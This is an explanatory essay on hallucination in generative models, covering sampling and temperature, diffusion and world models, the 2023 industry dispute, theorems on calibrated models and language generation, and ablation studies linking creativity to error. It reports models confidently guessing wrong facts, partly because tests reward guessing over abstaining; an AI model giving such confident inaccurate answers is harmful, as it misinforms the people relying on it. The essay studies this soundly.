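# Hallucination in generative models: when invented content is useful and when it is a defect

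## What the dispute is about

A generative model is a machine-learning system that learns the patterns in a body of data and then produces new text, images, video, molecular structures or other complex data of the same kind. ChatGPT, image generators and some weather forecasts use generative models. In *Hallucination, reliability, and the role of generative AI in science*, the philosopher Charles Rathkopf (2025) also requires that the outputs go beyond the exact instances in the training data, which excludes databases that can only return stored examples.

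Generative models produce content that nobody gave them. Some of it is useful, such as an unexpected angle for an advertising campaign, but some is false and looks as convincing as the rest. Rathkopf cites medical-imaging systems that have drawn a fracture-like line across an unbroken bone. Engineers call such errors hallucinations. Since 2023, executives, engineers and philosophers have disagreed about whether hallucination is simply a defect, or whether a model's ability to invent depends on it, so that eliminating hallucination would also eliminate that ability.

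### How a generative model produces its output

Most of the argument has concerned language models, which produce text. A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. It is trained on an enormous quantity of real text, mostly from the web. At each position, the training program compares the model's prediction with the token that actually followed and adjusts the model to make that token more probable. *Speech and Language Processing*, a textbook by Jurafsky and Martin (2026), uses the opening "So long and thanks for" as an example. With the vocabulary cut down to four words, the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08.

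To write text, the system samples a word, meaning it picks one at random in proportion to these probabilities. It then adds the word to the text and computes new probabilities for the next word. Over many runs, "all" would follow the opening about 44% of the time and "that" about 8%. No step checks whether the resulting sentence is true.

Everything already in the text affects how likely each possible next word is. Engineers call this conditioning. After a question about who wrote *The Origin of Species*, "Charles" becomes very likely, and once "Charles" is in place, so does "Darwin". The model conditions on the user's prompt, on any document that a program fetches and pastes in ahead of the question, and on its own earlier output, so a wrong word near the start can lead to more wrong words later.

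Temperature is a number that changes how adventurous the sampling is. Before it has probabilities, the model has a raw score for each word; in the textbook example the scores are 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5. A function called softmax turns scores into probabilities, and temperature, written τ, divides every score first:

p(w) = exp(u_w / τ) / Σ_v exp(u_v / τ)

Here u_w is the score of word w, and the sum runs over all the words in the vocabulary. At τ = 1 the probabilities stay the same. At 0.5 the probability of "all" rises from 0.44 to 0.59, and at 0.1 it reaches 0.95, so the model nearly always chooses that word. At 10 it falls to 0.27, barely above the other three. Jurafsky and Martin explain that always taking the most likely word gives generic and often repetitive text. They add that sampling from the unaltered probabilities produces strange sentences, because a real vocabulary contains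 many odd words that are individually improbable but together come up fairly often.

The evidence that a higher temperature makes a model more creative is poor. In *Before and After Temperature*, Parupudi, Ponnada and colleagues (2026) had a small language model respond to 500 creative prompts at temperatures of 0.3, 0.8 and 1.5, and used two other models to rank the three responses by creativity. One judge ranked the 1.5 response last on 499 prompts and the other on all 500, while the 0.8 and 0.3 responses ranked close together. The judges were instructed to penalize incoherence, which partly determined the result. But the word probabilities also suggest that incoherence was the cause. At 1.5, about 13% of the probability was on words outside the unaltered model's set of plausible words, compared with less than 2% at 0.8.

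Higher temperature can make output more varied. *How Creative Are Large Language Models in Generating Molecules?* (2026) describes a molecule design test in which the molecules became more diverse as temperature rose from 0.25 to 1.5, but noticeably fewer were valid at 1.25 and above. *Beyond Divergent Creativity* (2026) reports that in language tasks, the output of some model families became more novel at higher temperatures, while that of others became less novel. Users of some recent models cannot adjust temperature. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, lists it among the settings that no longer affect Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7.

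Diffusion models are common in image generation and in science. Training starts with a real example, such as a photograph, and adds random noise in many small steps until almost nothing else is left. The network learns to reverse these steps. Rathkopf explains that it learns an approximation to the score function, the gradient of the logarithm of the data's probability density. At any noisy point, this gradient gives the direction in which a small change would make the picture more like the training data. To generate a picture, the system starts with noise and follows these directions until a picture emerges. Because a diffusion model revises the whole picture at every step, instead of producing one word after another as a language model does, it suits things whose distant parts have to fit together, such as a protein or a weather map. Conditioning still applies, since a written description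 can steer the removal of noise, and the result is still a draw from a learned distribution.

A world model predicts how an environment will change, often in response to actions. For instance, it might predict what a video game screen will show next if the player moves left. *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* (Hansen and Wang, 2026) breaks the process into three operations. An encoder compresses the current picture into a numerical code, a dynamics model predicts the next code from the current one and the chosen action, and a decoder turns the prediction back into a picture. Using each prediction as the starting point for the next gives a sequence called a rollout. Robots and game-playing programs can use rollouts to plan, so a prediction error may lead them to act wrongly.

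These types overlap. Hansen and Wang's world model generates one frame at a time, much as a language model generates one word at a time, but it makes each frame by removing noise.

### Invented content, hallucination, target and drift

Invented content is anything in an output, useful or not, that neither the input nor the real world supplied. According to the Associated Press report by O'Brien (2023), *Tech experts are starting to doubt that ChatGPT and A.I. ‘hallucinations’ will…*, Delhi computer scientist Ganesh Bagler has spent years getting AI systems to devise new versions of biryani. A biryani recipe that no cook has written down is invented content, whether or not the dish is good.

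The target of an output is the real thing that people take it to describe. The target of an X-ray image is the patient's bone. A new recipe has no target, because there is no existing dish that it could describe incorrectly.

Hallucination is invented content that looks plausible but is wrong about its target. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in the autumn. Each answer has the form of a correct one, so a reader who did not already know the date could not tell from the answer alone that it was wrong.

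Drift occurs when a long generated sequence gradually departs from its starting facts or from the true course of events. Hansen and Wang give an example from the arcade game Pong, in which the ball jumps back into play when it should have scored a point. Any single frame still looks like Pong. The jump is sudden, but the rally continues when it should have ended, and the generated game moves further and further from the real one.

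The meaning of "hallucination" has changed over time. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, trace the word from machine translation, where around 2019 it meant a translation unrelated to the source text. In work on automatic summaries, it came to mean any statement that the source document did not support, even a true one. Later writers widened it to include factual errors in general. Liu and colleagues argue that all these uses involve comparing the output with some reference, usually an unstated one, and that anyone who alleges a hallucination should name that reference. They say an output contains a hallucination if at least one of its claims is false, given a stated reference world and a stated rule for which source prevails when sources conflict.

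One case concerns Freedonia, a country that exists only in the 1933 Marx Brothers film *Duck Soup*. A user asks for its capital, and the system retrieves an encyclopedia entry describing the country as fictional, with no real capital. The answer "Freedstadt" is then false, but if the user had asked for a scene in a sequel, the same name would not have contradicted anything.

Liu and colleagues want their definition to exclude errors of incentive, where a model's internal state reflects uncertainty but training has rewarded a confident answer. Yet a confident wrong answer contains a false claim, so it meets their formal test. Kalai and colleagues count such guesses as hallucinations, and this broader usage seems better for this dispute, since a person who relies on a wrong birthday is misinformed whether or not the model was uncertain.

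### How the dispute began

When Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, visited Delhi in June 2023, Bagler told him that hallucinations might be acceptable in ChatGPT but were serious in a recipe. According to O'Brien, Altman replied that there is "a balance between creativity and perfect accuracy" and that models would have to learn which one a user wanted. He expected people to stop discussing the problem within a year and a half or two years. They were still discussing it in September 2025, when Kalai and colleagues, three of them at OpenAI, wrote that the latest models continued to hallucinate.

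O'Brien's report also quoted Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, who said hallucination "isn't fixable" because language models only ever make things up and are right by chance. In the same report, Shane Orlick, president of Jasper, a company whose software helps marketing firms write pitches, called hallucinations "an added bonus" that gave his customers ideas they would not otherwise have had.

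The disagreement became famous that September through an exchange at Dreamforce, the annual conference of the business-software company Salesforce. In his keynote, chief executive Marc Benioff said of the industry, "They call them hallucinations. I call them lies." He called language models "very convincing liars" and said that was no good in front of a customer or an employee. ITPro's *Dreamforce 2023* quotes his remarks at length. Benioff had a commercial interest in the point, since Salesforce was promoting a "Trust Layer" for its own AI tools. "Lies" is also a stronger word than he needed, because a lie requires an intention to deceive and the sampling loop can produce a false date without one.

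According to ITPro's *AI, hallucinations and Foo Fighters at Dreamforce 2023*, Benioff interviewed Altman on stage a few hours later and asked about the same problem. Altman answered that much of the systems' value is "heavily related to the fact that they do hallucinate". He said that good databases already exist for looking things up, and that the power of the new systems lies in coming up with ideas. In Salesforce's edited transcript, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*, he also wished for models that are creative when the user wants creativity and factual when the user wants facts. In the version printed in TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI chief* (2023), he added that OpenAI was working on that. The "naive" solution would be to forbid a model to state anything it was not completely sure of. Altman thought this was feasible, but that the result would lack "the magic that people like so much".

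On 9 December 2023, Andrej Karpathy, an OpenAI co-founder who was then working at the company, called language models "dream machines" in a post, which Willison (2023) excerpted. He argued that prompts direct the dream, that the result is usually useful, and that people call it hallucination only when it contains factual errors. According to The Decoder's *Here is an interesting take on LLM hallucinations by Andrej Karpathy*, he also said that a language model is "100% dreaming" and has a hallucination problem, while a search engine is "0% dreaming" and has a creativity problem because it can only return what already exists.

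Most repetitions of the slogan leave out Karpathy's distinction between a language model and an assistant built on it. Neowin's *Bug or a feature?* reports that he called hallucination the language model's "greatest feature" but agreed that people do not want an assistant such as ChatGPT to hallucinate. An assistant is a larger system that contains a language model, and its makers can add retrieved documents, comparison between several samples, or outside tools. He wrote that an assistant's hallucinations should be fixed.

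Karpathy and Benioff therefore disagree less than they seem to. Karpathy uses "hallucination" for all sampling, even when the output is true. Benioff uses it for false statements that reach a customer, which Karpathy also wants to eliminate. Altman's remarks fall somewhere between the two uses, because the value he describes comes from new ideas, which need not be false statements. Apart from this difference in terms, the factual question is whether developers can remove the false statements and keep the new ideas.

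### The argument in five premises

These speakers' remarks suggest an argument for tolerating hallucination in some places and fighting it in others, though none of them laid out a complete one. The argument has five premises, the last of which is also its conclusion.

1. Invention and error come from one process. This is Karpathy's claim in plainer words. It requires more than that a good story idea and a false birthday should come out of the same network. The same operation has to produce both, with no separate faulty part that an engineer could find and repair. The sampling loop makes this believable for a language model working alone. The claim must also hold for diffusion models and world models, whose errors arise in other ways, and it has to set aside mistakes that a model merely copies from its training data.

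2. Suppressing one suppresses the other. Altman's warning about lost magic depends on this, and the computer scientist Chris Callison-Burch voices a milder form of the worry in Communications of the ACM's *Shining a Light on AI Hallucinations*, where he describes the challenge as getting accurate results without undermining brainstorming. A common origin is not enough to establish it, since a later check might catch the false birthday and let the story idea through. Every practical way of reducing error would have to cost some originality: different training, retrieved documents, checks on the finished output, a readiness to answer "I don't know". Altman's own hope for a model that is creative or factual on demand assumes that at least some of this cost is avoidable.

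3. Invention is harmless in creative work. Orlick's "added bonus" implies as much, and Altman told Benioff that creative work can tolerate the flaws of current systems "quite well". For this to be true, creative outputs must have no target, or nobody may rely on what they imply about it. The inventions must also be good, or at least cheap to throw away. Bagler's recipes are creative work, and one wrong ingredient can make the meal inedible. An essay on creativity, The MIT Press Reader's *“Hallucinating” AIs Sound Creative, but Let’s Not Celebrate Being Wrong*, raises a different difficulty. Human creativity typically joins generating ideas to evaluating them, and sampling on its own provides only the generating.

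4. Invention is harmful in science. The phantom fracture is the obvious support, along with Rathkopf's report that AlphaFold 3, a model that predicts molecular structures, has generated detailed structure where none exists. The premise needs such errors to reach scientific conclusions before anyone catches them, and it needs science to have little use for untested inventions. Rathkopf doubts that all of these errors matter equally, and he reserves the term "corrosive hallucination" for those that mislead substantively and resist systematic anticipation. He also points out that an output unlike any known example may be a mistake or may be a discovery.

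5. So people should set their tolerance for invented content by field, high in the arts and low in the sciences. Even if everything above were true, this would need the fields to be uniform enough for the label "creative" or "scientific" to predict the damage. A chemist may read a generated structure as information about a real molecule, which is evidential use, or may send it to the laboratory as a candidate for testing, which is exploratory use. A novelist who asks a chatbot which streets existed in Paris in 1850 is making evidential use of the answer, although the book is fiction. If both uses are common within one field, the field is a poor guide to how much invention anyone should accept.

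## Why invention and error come from the same process

Premise 1 is true only if the same operation produces both the new story idea and the false birthday. Four sets of proven results bear on this: two about text, one about diffusion models and one about restoring damaged images. Each depends on assumptions that limit how far it supports the premise.

### Facts that follow no pattern

Kalai and Vempala (2023) begin *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* by distinguishing predicting text from writing it. Their example is a sentence about a woman named Alexa Wilkins having a tuna sandwich for lunch last Tuesday. A phone keyboard that suggests the next word should offer "sandwich" after "tuna", since people often write such sentences. A program that used the same probabilities to compose its own sentence about somebody's lunch would produce one that was fluent and almost certainly false.

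The theorem covers arbitrary facts, meaning facts that nobody could work out from other facts, such as a person's birthday or, usually, what they ate for lunch. It doesn't explain mistakes in arithmetic, because a model that has learned the rules of addition can add numbers that never appeared together in its training data.

The result applies to base models, which have been pretrained on a large body of text but have had none of the later training that turns them into assistants. Kalai and Vempala assumed favorable conditions, in which every statement in the training data is true and the world does not change. They also assumed that false statements of the relevant kind far outnumber true ones, and that the training data contain no clue to which of the unseen statements are true.

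The last condition is calibration. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which she gave a 30% chance. For a language model, Kalai and Vempala require that the statements it produces with a given probability appear in real text, on average, with the same probability.

The proof depends on estimating how much the training data left out. Suppose a training set contains 10,000 birthday statements, and 2,000 of them are about people whose birthday appears only once. By a method that goes back to Alan Turing, this 20% share is a good estimate of the chance that the next birthday statement from the same source will not be in the training set. A calibrated model has to give unseen statements at least roughly that much probability. Nearly all of it goes to false dates, because each person has 364 wrong birthdays and one right one, and nothing in the data distinguishes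 the true unseen statements from the false ones.

Kalai and colleagues extended the result to models that answer questions and can reply "I don't know". In their version, the following holds with a probability of at least 99%:

error rate ≥ s − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

N is the number of training examples, s is the share of them that contain a fact seen only once, m is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question allows, and δ measures miscalibration. For birthdays m is 364, so the second term is about 0.005. With s at 20% and 100 million examples, the third term is about 0.015, and a perfectly calibrated model must get at least 18% of birthday questions wrong. With one million examples, the guaranteed minimum error rate drops below 8%, though the actual rate may be higher. The usual summary, that 20% of facts seen once means errors on at least about 20%, is accurate for very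 large training sets. Kalai and colleagues also describe a calibrated algorithm whose error rate is barely above s, so nobody can raise the bound by much.

A model can avoid the bound by abstaining, because this can raise δ. For the answers to which the model gives a probability above 1/m, δ is the difference between their total probability under the model and their total frequency in real text. Suppose that 90% of birthday questions in the training text get an answer and the other 10% get "I don't know". A model that always says "I don't know" has a δ of 0.9, the difference between 100% and 10%. This makes the right-hand side of the formula negative, so the theorem no longer requires any errors. A model that abstained only about people missing from its training data would also avoid the bound, with a much smaller δ. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a program with a calculator and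 a fixed database of questions and answers, which replies "I don't know" to everything else.

Pretraining pushes δ toward zero, so base models do not usually behave like this. If a model gives its favored answers too much or too little probability overall, multiplying those probabilities by a constant would improve its fit to the training text, so training tends to close the gap. Later training can reopen it. OpenAI found that GPT-4 was closely calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining but less so after reinforcement learning. Kalai and colleagues conclude that hallucinations are inevitable "only for base models" and attribute their persistence in finished assistants largely to tests that reward guessing.

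Controlled simulations by Miao and Kearns in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) support the link between hallucination and rare facts. The hallucination rate rose roughly linearly with the share of facts that appeared only once in the training data. Miao and Kearns then deliberately made the model less calibrated by giving extra weight to 312 training examples, about 6% of the total, which in some cases halved the hallucination rate. The results fit the theory closely, but the simulations were much simpler than the training of a commercial model.

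The theorem also doesn't explain some notorious errors, such as invented references. Kalai and Vempala point out that most published articles appear in several places, such as bibliographies and their authors' web pages, so the theorem gives no statistical reason for a model to make one up. A model may still do so because it lacks the capacity to store every title.

Other errors come from a part of the model that engineers can improve. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, it answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. The model receives the word as the tokens "D", "EEP", "SEE" and "K", which makes its letters harder to count. A related model, DeepSeek-R1, uses extra reasoning to spell the word out before counting, and it reliably gets the right answer. V3's miscounting is the kind of separate fault that premise 1 rules out.

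Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, come closest to stating premise 1 as a theorem. They define innovation as the probability a model gives to statements absent from its training data, and drop the requirement that the model be calibrated. Suppose that at most 1,000 statements are true and that a million statements are unseen. If a model puts 10% of its probability on unseen statements, then with 95% certainty at least 98% of that probability falls on false ones. A model that spreads this probability thinly puts most of it on false statements, because they far outnumber true ones. If it concentrates the probability on a few unseen statements instead, it cannot tell which are true, so it almost certainly picks false ones.

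The result is a weaker argument against invention than it sounds. The framework defines a fact as any statement that the source of the training data could have produced, and a hallucination as anything else. An original short story that the source could not have produced is therefore a hallucination, even though it misinforms nobody. The framework also rests on the assumption that the data hold no clue to unseen truths, which excludes cases where a model has learned a rule and applies it to something new.

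Das and Srivastava tested the idea on small models that predict each word from the previous one to six words. They trained the models on 2,350 customer reviews and had a person and four language models judge whether each output could be a review. Failures correlated closely with innovation across the models, but a model that uses only the last few words will inevitably produce a lot of nonsense. They leave open whether large language models show the same pattern, and suggest that feedback on outputs might reduce hallucination without stopping innovation.

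### Covering a whole language without mistakes

Another line of work treats generation as a game, without using probability. *Language Generation in the Limit* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2024) defines a language as any infinite set of strings, such as the grammatical sentences of English or a set of numbers. An opponent secretly picks one language from a list of candidates and reveals its members one at a time. After each, the generator must produce a member that the opponent has not yet revealed. The generator gets no feedback on whether its answers are right. It succeeds if it makes only finitely many mistakes.

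One of their examples uses sets of whole numbers. In a simplified version, the secret set either starts at some number and continues upward forever, or contains every whole number, positive and negative. Suppose the opponent has revealed 3, 0, 7 and −5. A generator that always names a number higher than any it has seen will never be wrong. But if the secret set contains every whole number, this generator will never produce −6 or anything below it. To cover the full set, it must eventually include −6, which is an error if the set starts at −5. More examples do not help, because no finite list of numbers can show that the set has no lowest member.

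Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that a generator can succeed for every countable list of candidate languages (one that can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on). This was surprising because results from the 1960s and 1980s had shown that no algorithm can work out which language the opponent picked, except for restricted lists. Their generator succeeds without identifying the language. It keeps a chain of candidates, each inside the one before, and moves to smaller and smaller ones. Early on it draws from a set that is too large and makes mistakes. Later it stops making mistakes, but it may be drawing from only a tiny part of the true language, a narrowing that researchers call mode collapse.

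They left open whether a better generator could avoid both problems. In *On the Limits of Language Generation*, Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024) showed that for most interesting lists of candidate languages, it cannot. In their setting, the generator sees random samples from the true language instead of examples chosen by an opponent, and it must eventually be able to produce every unseen string in that language and no others. No such generator exists if no algorithm can identify the true language from the list. The proof covers any system for which a computer can determine whether a given string is among its possible outputs, including every model that writes one token at a time. The result still holds if the generator is allowed to miss a finite number of strings, provided that its set of possible outputs eventually stops changing.

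*Exploring Facets of Language Generation in the Limit* (Charikar and Pabbaraju, 2024) independently studied the same trade-off, using a slightly different definition of full coverage. A follow-up, *On Characterizations for Language Generation* (2024), found the trade-off under every formal definition of breadth used in earlier work.

The impossibility depends on the generator being given only correct examples. Kalavasis and colleagues showed that if it is also given strings outside the language, it can achieve accuracy and full coverage for any countable list of languages. In the number game, learning that −6 is not in the set would rule out the set of all whole numbers. Kalavasis and colleagues take their result as evidence that feedback after pretraining can reduce hallucination without narrowing a model's range.

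Later work required the generator to produce a large part of the language instead of all of it. Kleinberg and Wei (2025), in *Density Measures for Language Generation*, ordered the members of the true language and measured what fraction of the first n the generator eventually produces, as n grows. They found a generator that makes finitely many mistakes and always covers at least an eighth of the language. Seven months later, in *Language Generation and Identification From Partial Enumeration* (2025), they raised the figure to one half and proved that no generator can guarantee more.

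The generator misses the other half because the opponent can reveal about half of the strings first, not because avoiding errors limits the generator. The opponent could do this even if the generator knew the language from the start. On this measure, a generator that has to work out what is valid from examples alone can therefore guarantee as much coverage as one that already knows the language.

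That conclusion depends on measuring coverage over the whole language. A generator might cover half of the language and still leave out a topic or a style almost entirely. In *Characterizing Local Breadth in Language Generation*, Kleinberg and Wei (2026) therefore required good coverage in every sufficiently large region. For some lists of candidate languages, no generator can guarantee more than zero coverage in every such region. Kleinberg and Wei also arranged strings in two or more dimensions, as language models do when they represent text by lists of numbers. There, the generator that does best if one language is the true one may have to do worse if another is, so its designer has to decide which possible languages matter most.

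Tolerating errors sometimes helps a generator succeed, but it does not guarantee greater range. In *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation*, Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang (2026) let a generator make errors forever, as long as their rate stays below a set limit. A generator can succeed on countable collections with finitely many errors, but on some uncountable collections it can succeed only if errors continue, though they can become so rare that their long-run rate is zero. They also construct a collection for which a generator can stay accurate but can never cover more than a vanishing fraction of the language, however many errors it makes.

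These theorems place no limit on computing power, so their negative results come from missing information, and no improvement in architecture would remove them. They also set no limit on how long success takes, so a generator that stops making mistakes after a trillion attempts counts as a success. "Breadth" here means covering valid strings, not having original ideas. The useful part for premise 1 is the number −6, because a generator produces it the same way whether it is a correct new member or an error, and the examples do not contain the fact that determines which it is.

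### New images from imperfect learning

A diffusion model that learned its training task perfectly would invent nothing, because the exact score function for a finite set of training pictures leads a noisy picture back to one of them. *Information Spreading in Diffusion Models from Effective Field Theory* (2026) notes that the training objective favors memorization, yet working models produce new images that seem to remix the old ones. Something must therefore keep these models from learning the exact score function.

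One cause is smoothing. In *Understanding Hallucinations in Diffusion Models through Mode Interpolation*, Aithal, Maini and colleagues (2024) trained a diffusion model on 50,000 single numbers instead of pictures. The numbers came from three narrow clusters centered on 1, 2 and 3, each with a standard deviation of 0.05. A value of 1.5 is ten standard deviations from the nearest center, so it practically never occurs in the training data. When they drew 100 million samples from the model, some fell in the gaps between clusters.

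The score function explains why. When almost no noise is left, the correct score is about −200 just below 1.5, which pushes the sample strongly toward 1, and about +200 just above 1.5, which pushes it toward 2. This change happens within roughly a hundredth of a unit. A neural network learns a smoother curve that passes gradually through zero, so a sample near 1.5 gets only a weak push and can stay there.

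Fewer samples fell between clusters when the model had more training data or removed the noise in more steps. When Aithal and colleagues moved the third cluster from position 3 to position 4, samples in the wider gap became much rarer. They repeated the experiment in two dimensions with 25 clusters in a square grid, and the model produced in-between samples only between nearest neighbors.

Aithal and colleagues found similar errors in pictures. In one set of simple drawings, a triangle could appear only in the left column, a square only in the middle and a pentagon only on the right. The model trained on them sometimes drew the same shape twice. Another model, trained on 5,000 photographs of hands, produced hands with extra or missing fingers. The researchers call these outputs hallucinations because the training distribution does not contain them. By this definition, a picture can be a hallucination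 without being wrong about anything. An illustrator drawing an alien might want the extra finger that would be an error in an anatomy textbook.

*An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models* (Kamb and Ganguli, 2024) explains how imperfect learning can also produce good new pictures. The paper studies convolutional networks, which have two restrictions. Locality means that the network uses only nearby pixels to determine how to change each pixel. Equivariance means that it treats a patch the same way wherever the patch appears, so something it learned from the top left corner of one photograph can turn up at the bottom right of a new one.

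These restrictions prevent the network from identifying which training picture it is close to, so it cannot return to that picture. Each neighborhood moves toward some patch from the training set, and the patches can come from different pictures. The result is a mosaic whose adjacent pieces fit together but whose overall arrangement may be new. Kamb and Ganguli derived a formula for this process and compared its outputs with those of trained networks, picture by picture. On four standard image collections, their best model had a median r² between 0.94 and 0.96, where 1 is a perfect fit.

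*A Boltzmann Kernel for Discrete Diffusion* (2026) extends the account to diffusion models that work with separate symbols instead of continuous brightness values, and shows why small patches matter. There are 2^784 possible black-and-white pictures 28 pixels square, and no training set could contain more than a tiny fraction of them. A patch three pixels square has only 512 possible versions, so a modest training set can include most of the patches the model will need, and the model can then combine them into new pictures. As the patch grows to the size of the picture, the model returns to memorizing.

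This strongly supports premise 1, at least in these networks, because the novelty comes from a limit on what the network can learn. The same limit can cause errors. A process that compares only neighboring pixels may add a sixth finger, since every small patch around that finger looks like part of a normal hand. A network that processed the whole hand at once could avoid the mistake, but in Kamb and Ganguli's theory, a network that learned the whole picture exactly could not make new pictures.

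The theory closely fits networks built only from convolutions. But many commercial image generators also contain attention layers, which connect distant parts of a picture, so the theory may explain less of what they do.

Unwanted samples can be detected even though they come from the same process as useful ones. Aithal and colleagues noticed that when a sample was heading for a gap in the training distribution, the model's estimate of the finished result kept changing during the last steps. On their artificial datasets, discarding these unstable samples removed over 95% of hallucinations and kept 96% of the other samples. However, the filter detects departures from the training distribution, so it would presumably discard useful novelties along with mistakes.

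### Realistic detail and accurate detail

Restoring a damaged picture is the simplest case of the problem, because anyone who has the original can measure the error. Yochai Blau and Tomer Michaeli analyzed this case in *The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff* (2017). Distortion is the average difference between the restored picture and the original. Perceptual quality, as they define it, is how closely restored pictures as a group match the statistics of real ones. A restored face may therefore have perfect perceptual quality but look like a different person from the one in the original.

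If a pixel is equally likely to be 0 (black) or 1 (white), and the camera recorded nothing about it, a program that minimizes average squared error will answer 0.5, a medium gray. That answer is always off by 0.5, so its squared error is always 0.25. But the real pixel is never gray, so a program whose output must look realistic has to choose black or white at random. Its squared error is 0 half the time and 1 the other half. The average is 0.5, twice the error of the gray answer.

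Compromises are possible. The program could choose at random between a dark gray of 0.25 and a light gray of 0.75. Its average squared error would be 0.3125, better than the realistic guess and worse than the medium gray. *Characterization of the Distortion-Perception Tradeoff for Finite Channels with Arbitrary Metrics* (2024) gives the general definition:

D(P) = the smallest expected distortion among restorations whose distribution differs from that of real images by at most P

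Blau and Michaeli proved that the lowest achievable distortion, D, never rises as the demand for realism is loosened by increasing P. The curve is also convex, so the last steps toward perfect realism add the most distortion. Both properties hold for any measure of the difference between distributions that is itself convex in the restored distribution.

The accuracy lost to realism depends on how much information the damage destroyed. If the camera recorded the pixel correctly 90% of the time, the best guess would be 0.9 when it recorded white and 0.1 when it recorded black, with an average squared error of 0.09. Repeating the recorded value would be fully realistic and have an error of 0.10. The extra error from realism falls from 0.25 to 0.01, and with a perfect camera it disappears.

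Better software cannot remove the remaining penalty, but a more precise measurement can reduce it. Blau and Michaeli (2019), in *Rethinking Lossy Compression*, found a similar tradeoff in image compression, where requiring realistic images generally means using more data or accepting more distortion.

The random guess picks white by the same process whether the true pixel was white or black. A viewer can see that a gray area is a compromise but cannot tell a wrong white pixel from a right one, which matters a great deal in a medical scan.

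### What "inevitable" means

Some researchers make the broader claim that every language model must hallucinate, whatever its design. In *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025) support it with diagonalization, a method the mathematician Georg Cantor used to prove that some infinite sets are larger than others. They list all possible models and all possible questions, then define the correct answer to the first question as something other than the first model's answer. They do the same with the second model and the second question, and so on down the list, so that every model is wrong about at least one question.

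The argument is valid, but it defines the truth by contradicting the models' answers. It proves that no list of models contains one that would be right in every conceivable world, which doesn't mean that any model must be wrong about birthdays or chemistry in this one. Mohsin and colleagues also claim that each model fails on infinitely many questions, but their printed proof contains an error. It chooses the model to contradict at step k as k mod (k + 1), which is always k, so it contradicts each model only once. Returning to earlier models repeatedly would repair the proof, though the truth would still be artificial.

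They give a more natural example, the halting problem. In 1936 Turing proved that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop or run forever. So any model that has to answer yes or no will be wrong infinitely often. But their theorem allows only those two answers. A system could avoid ever being wrong by running each program for an hour, answering "it stops" if it has stopped, and otherwise saying "I don't know", though it would often be unhelpful.

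The other proofs of unavoidable error also depend on conditions of this kind. A base model must make false statements about rarely mentioned birthdays if it is calibrated. A generator cannot cover certain languages completely and accurately if it is given only correct examples. A restored image must contain unreliable detail if the measurement is poor and the image must look real. Changing the condition can remove the error, but the user may then get a refusal, a narrower range of outputs or a gray patch.

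The results on calibrated base models partly support Bender's claim that hallucination "isn't fixable", but they do not support it for an assistant that can look up a birthday or decline to give one.

Premise 1 is therefore true of a large and important group of errors. When the available data leave several continuations open, a model invents by choosing one of them, and the same choice can produce an error. Changing how the model chooses cannot by itself remove the wrong guesses and keep the right ones, because the information that separates them is missing. A later check can do so if it brings in that information from elsewhere. Miscounted letters and falsehoods copied from the training data have other causes, and developers can reduce them without affecting a model's ability to invent.

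## Whether reducing hallucination reduces creativity

Premise 2 is that suppressing error also suppresses invention. Researchers test this by altering a language model's network, the way it chooses words, or only its prompt, and then measuring how its originality and accuracy change.

Most of these experiments measure divergent creativity, which means producing varied and unusual ideas, rather than convergent creativity, which means finding a correct solution. Two tests come from psychology. In the Alternative Uses Test, a person or a model suggests uses for an object such as a brick. In the Divergent Association Task, the person or model lists ten words as unrelated in meaning as possible, and a program measures how far apart the words are in meaning.

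Mohsin and colleagues treat premise 2 almost as a law. They describe a trade-off with a weight, α, for how much creativity matters relative to accuracy in a given task. α is low for medical diagnosis and high for fiction, so no single setting of a model is best for everything. As evidence, they report that models tuned for factual accuracy get worse at predicting open-ended creative text. But a model could predict other people's stories badly and still write original ones. The weight doesn't establish a trade-off either, because it describes what a user prefers rather than what a model can do.

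### Switching off parts of a network

Earlier experiments found that creativity and hallucination often rise and fall together. *Shakespearean Sparks* (He, Zhang and Cheng, 2025), one of these experiments, studied decoding layers, the successive stages from which a program can read a model's prediction. Glazer, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *Creativity and Hallucinations Share Mechanisms in LLMs*, describe its result as a trade-off across decoding settings. They point out that such work measures only outputs, so it cannot show whether one internal process drives both.

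They looked for that process in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which have about 7 and 8 billion adjustable numbers and are small by current standards. Both models are stacks of layers. In each layer, attention heads bring in information from earlier words, and a block called an MLP processes the result. The attention heads and the MLP add their outputs to a running list of numbers called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model uses this list to compute the probabilities for the next word.

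Glazer and colleagues treated each attention head, and each quarter of an MLP block, as a separate component. They switched off one component at a time using mean ablation, which replaces a component's output with its average over a set of reference texts, so the output is the same for every input text.

Glazer and colleagues used two story-writing tests to find which components of each model mattered for creativity. In the first, the model wrote up to five sentences using three given words, such as "petrol", "diesel" and "pump", and had to avoid the obvious story about filling a vehicle. A program calculated "surprise", the average difference in meaning between one sentence and the next. In the second test, CS4, the model revised a story to meet between 7 and 39 requirements, and GPT-4 judged its creativity. For each model, the researchers selected the ten components whose removal reduced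 creativity most across the two tests.

They then removed the same components, again one at a time, while the model answered random samples of 2,000 quiz questions from TriviaQA and 2,000 questions from Natural Questions, which people had typed into a search engine. Several of the ten removals raised accuracy on both sets, and by far more than removing a typical component from a control group of 200 random ones. With one component removed, for example, Qwen correctly named Germany instead of Italy as the host of the 2006 World Cup. The models still predicted ordinary text almost as well as before, so general damage probably does not explain the loss of creativity.

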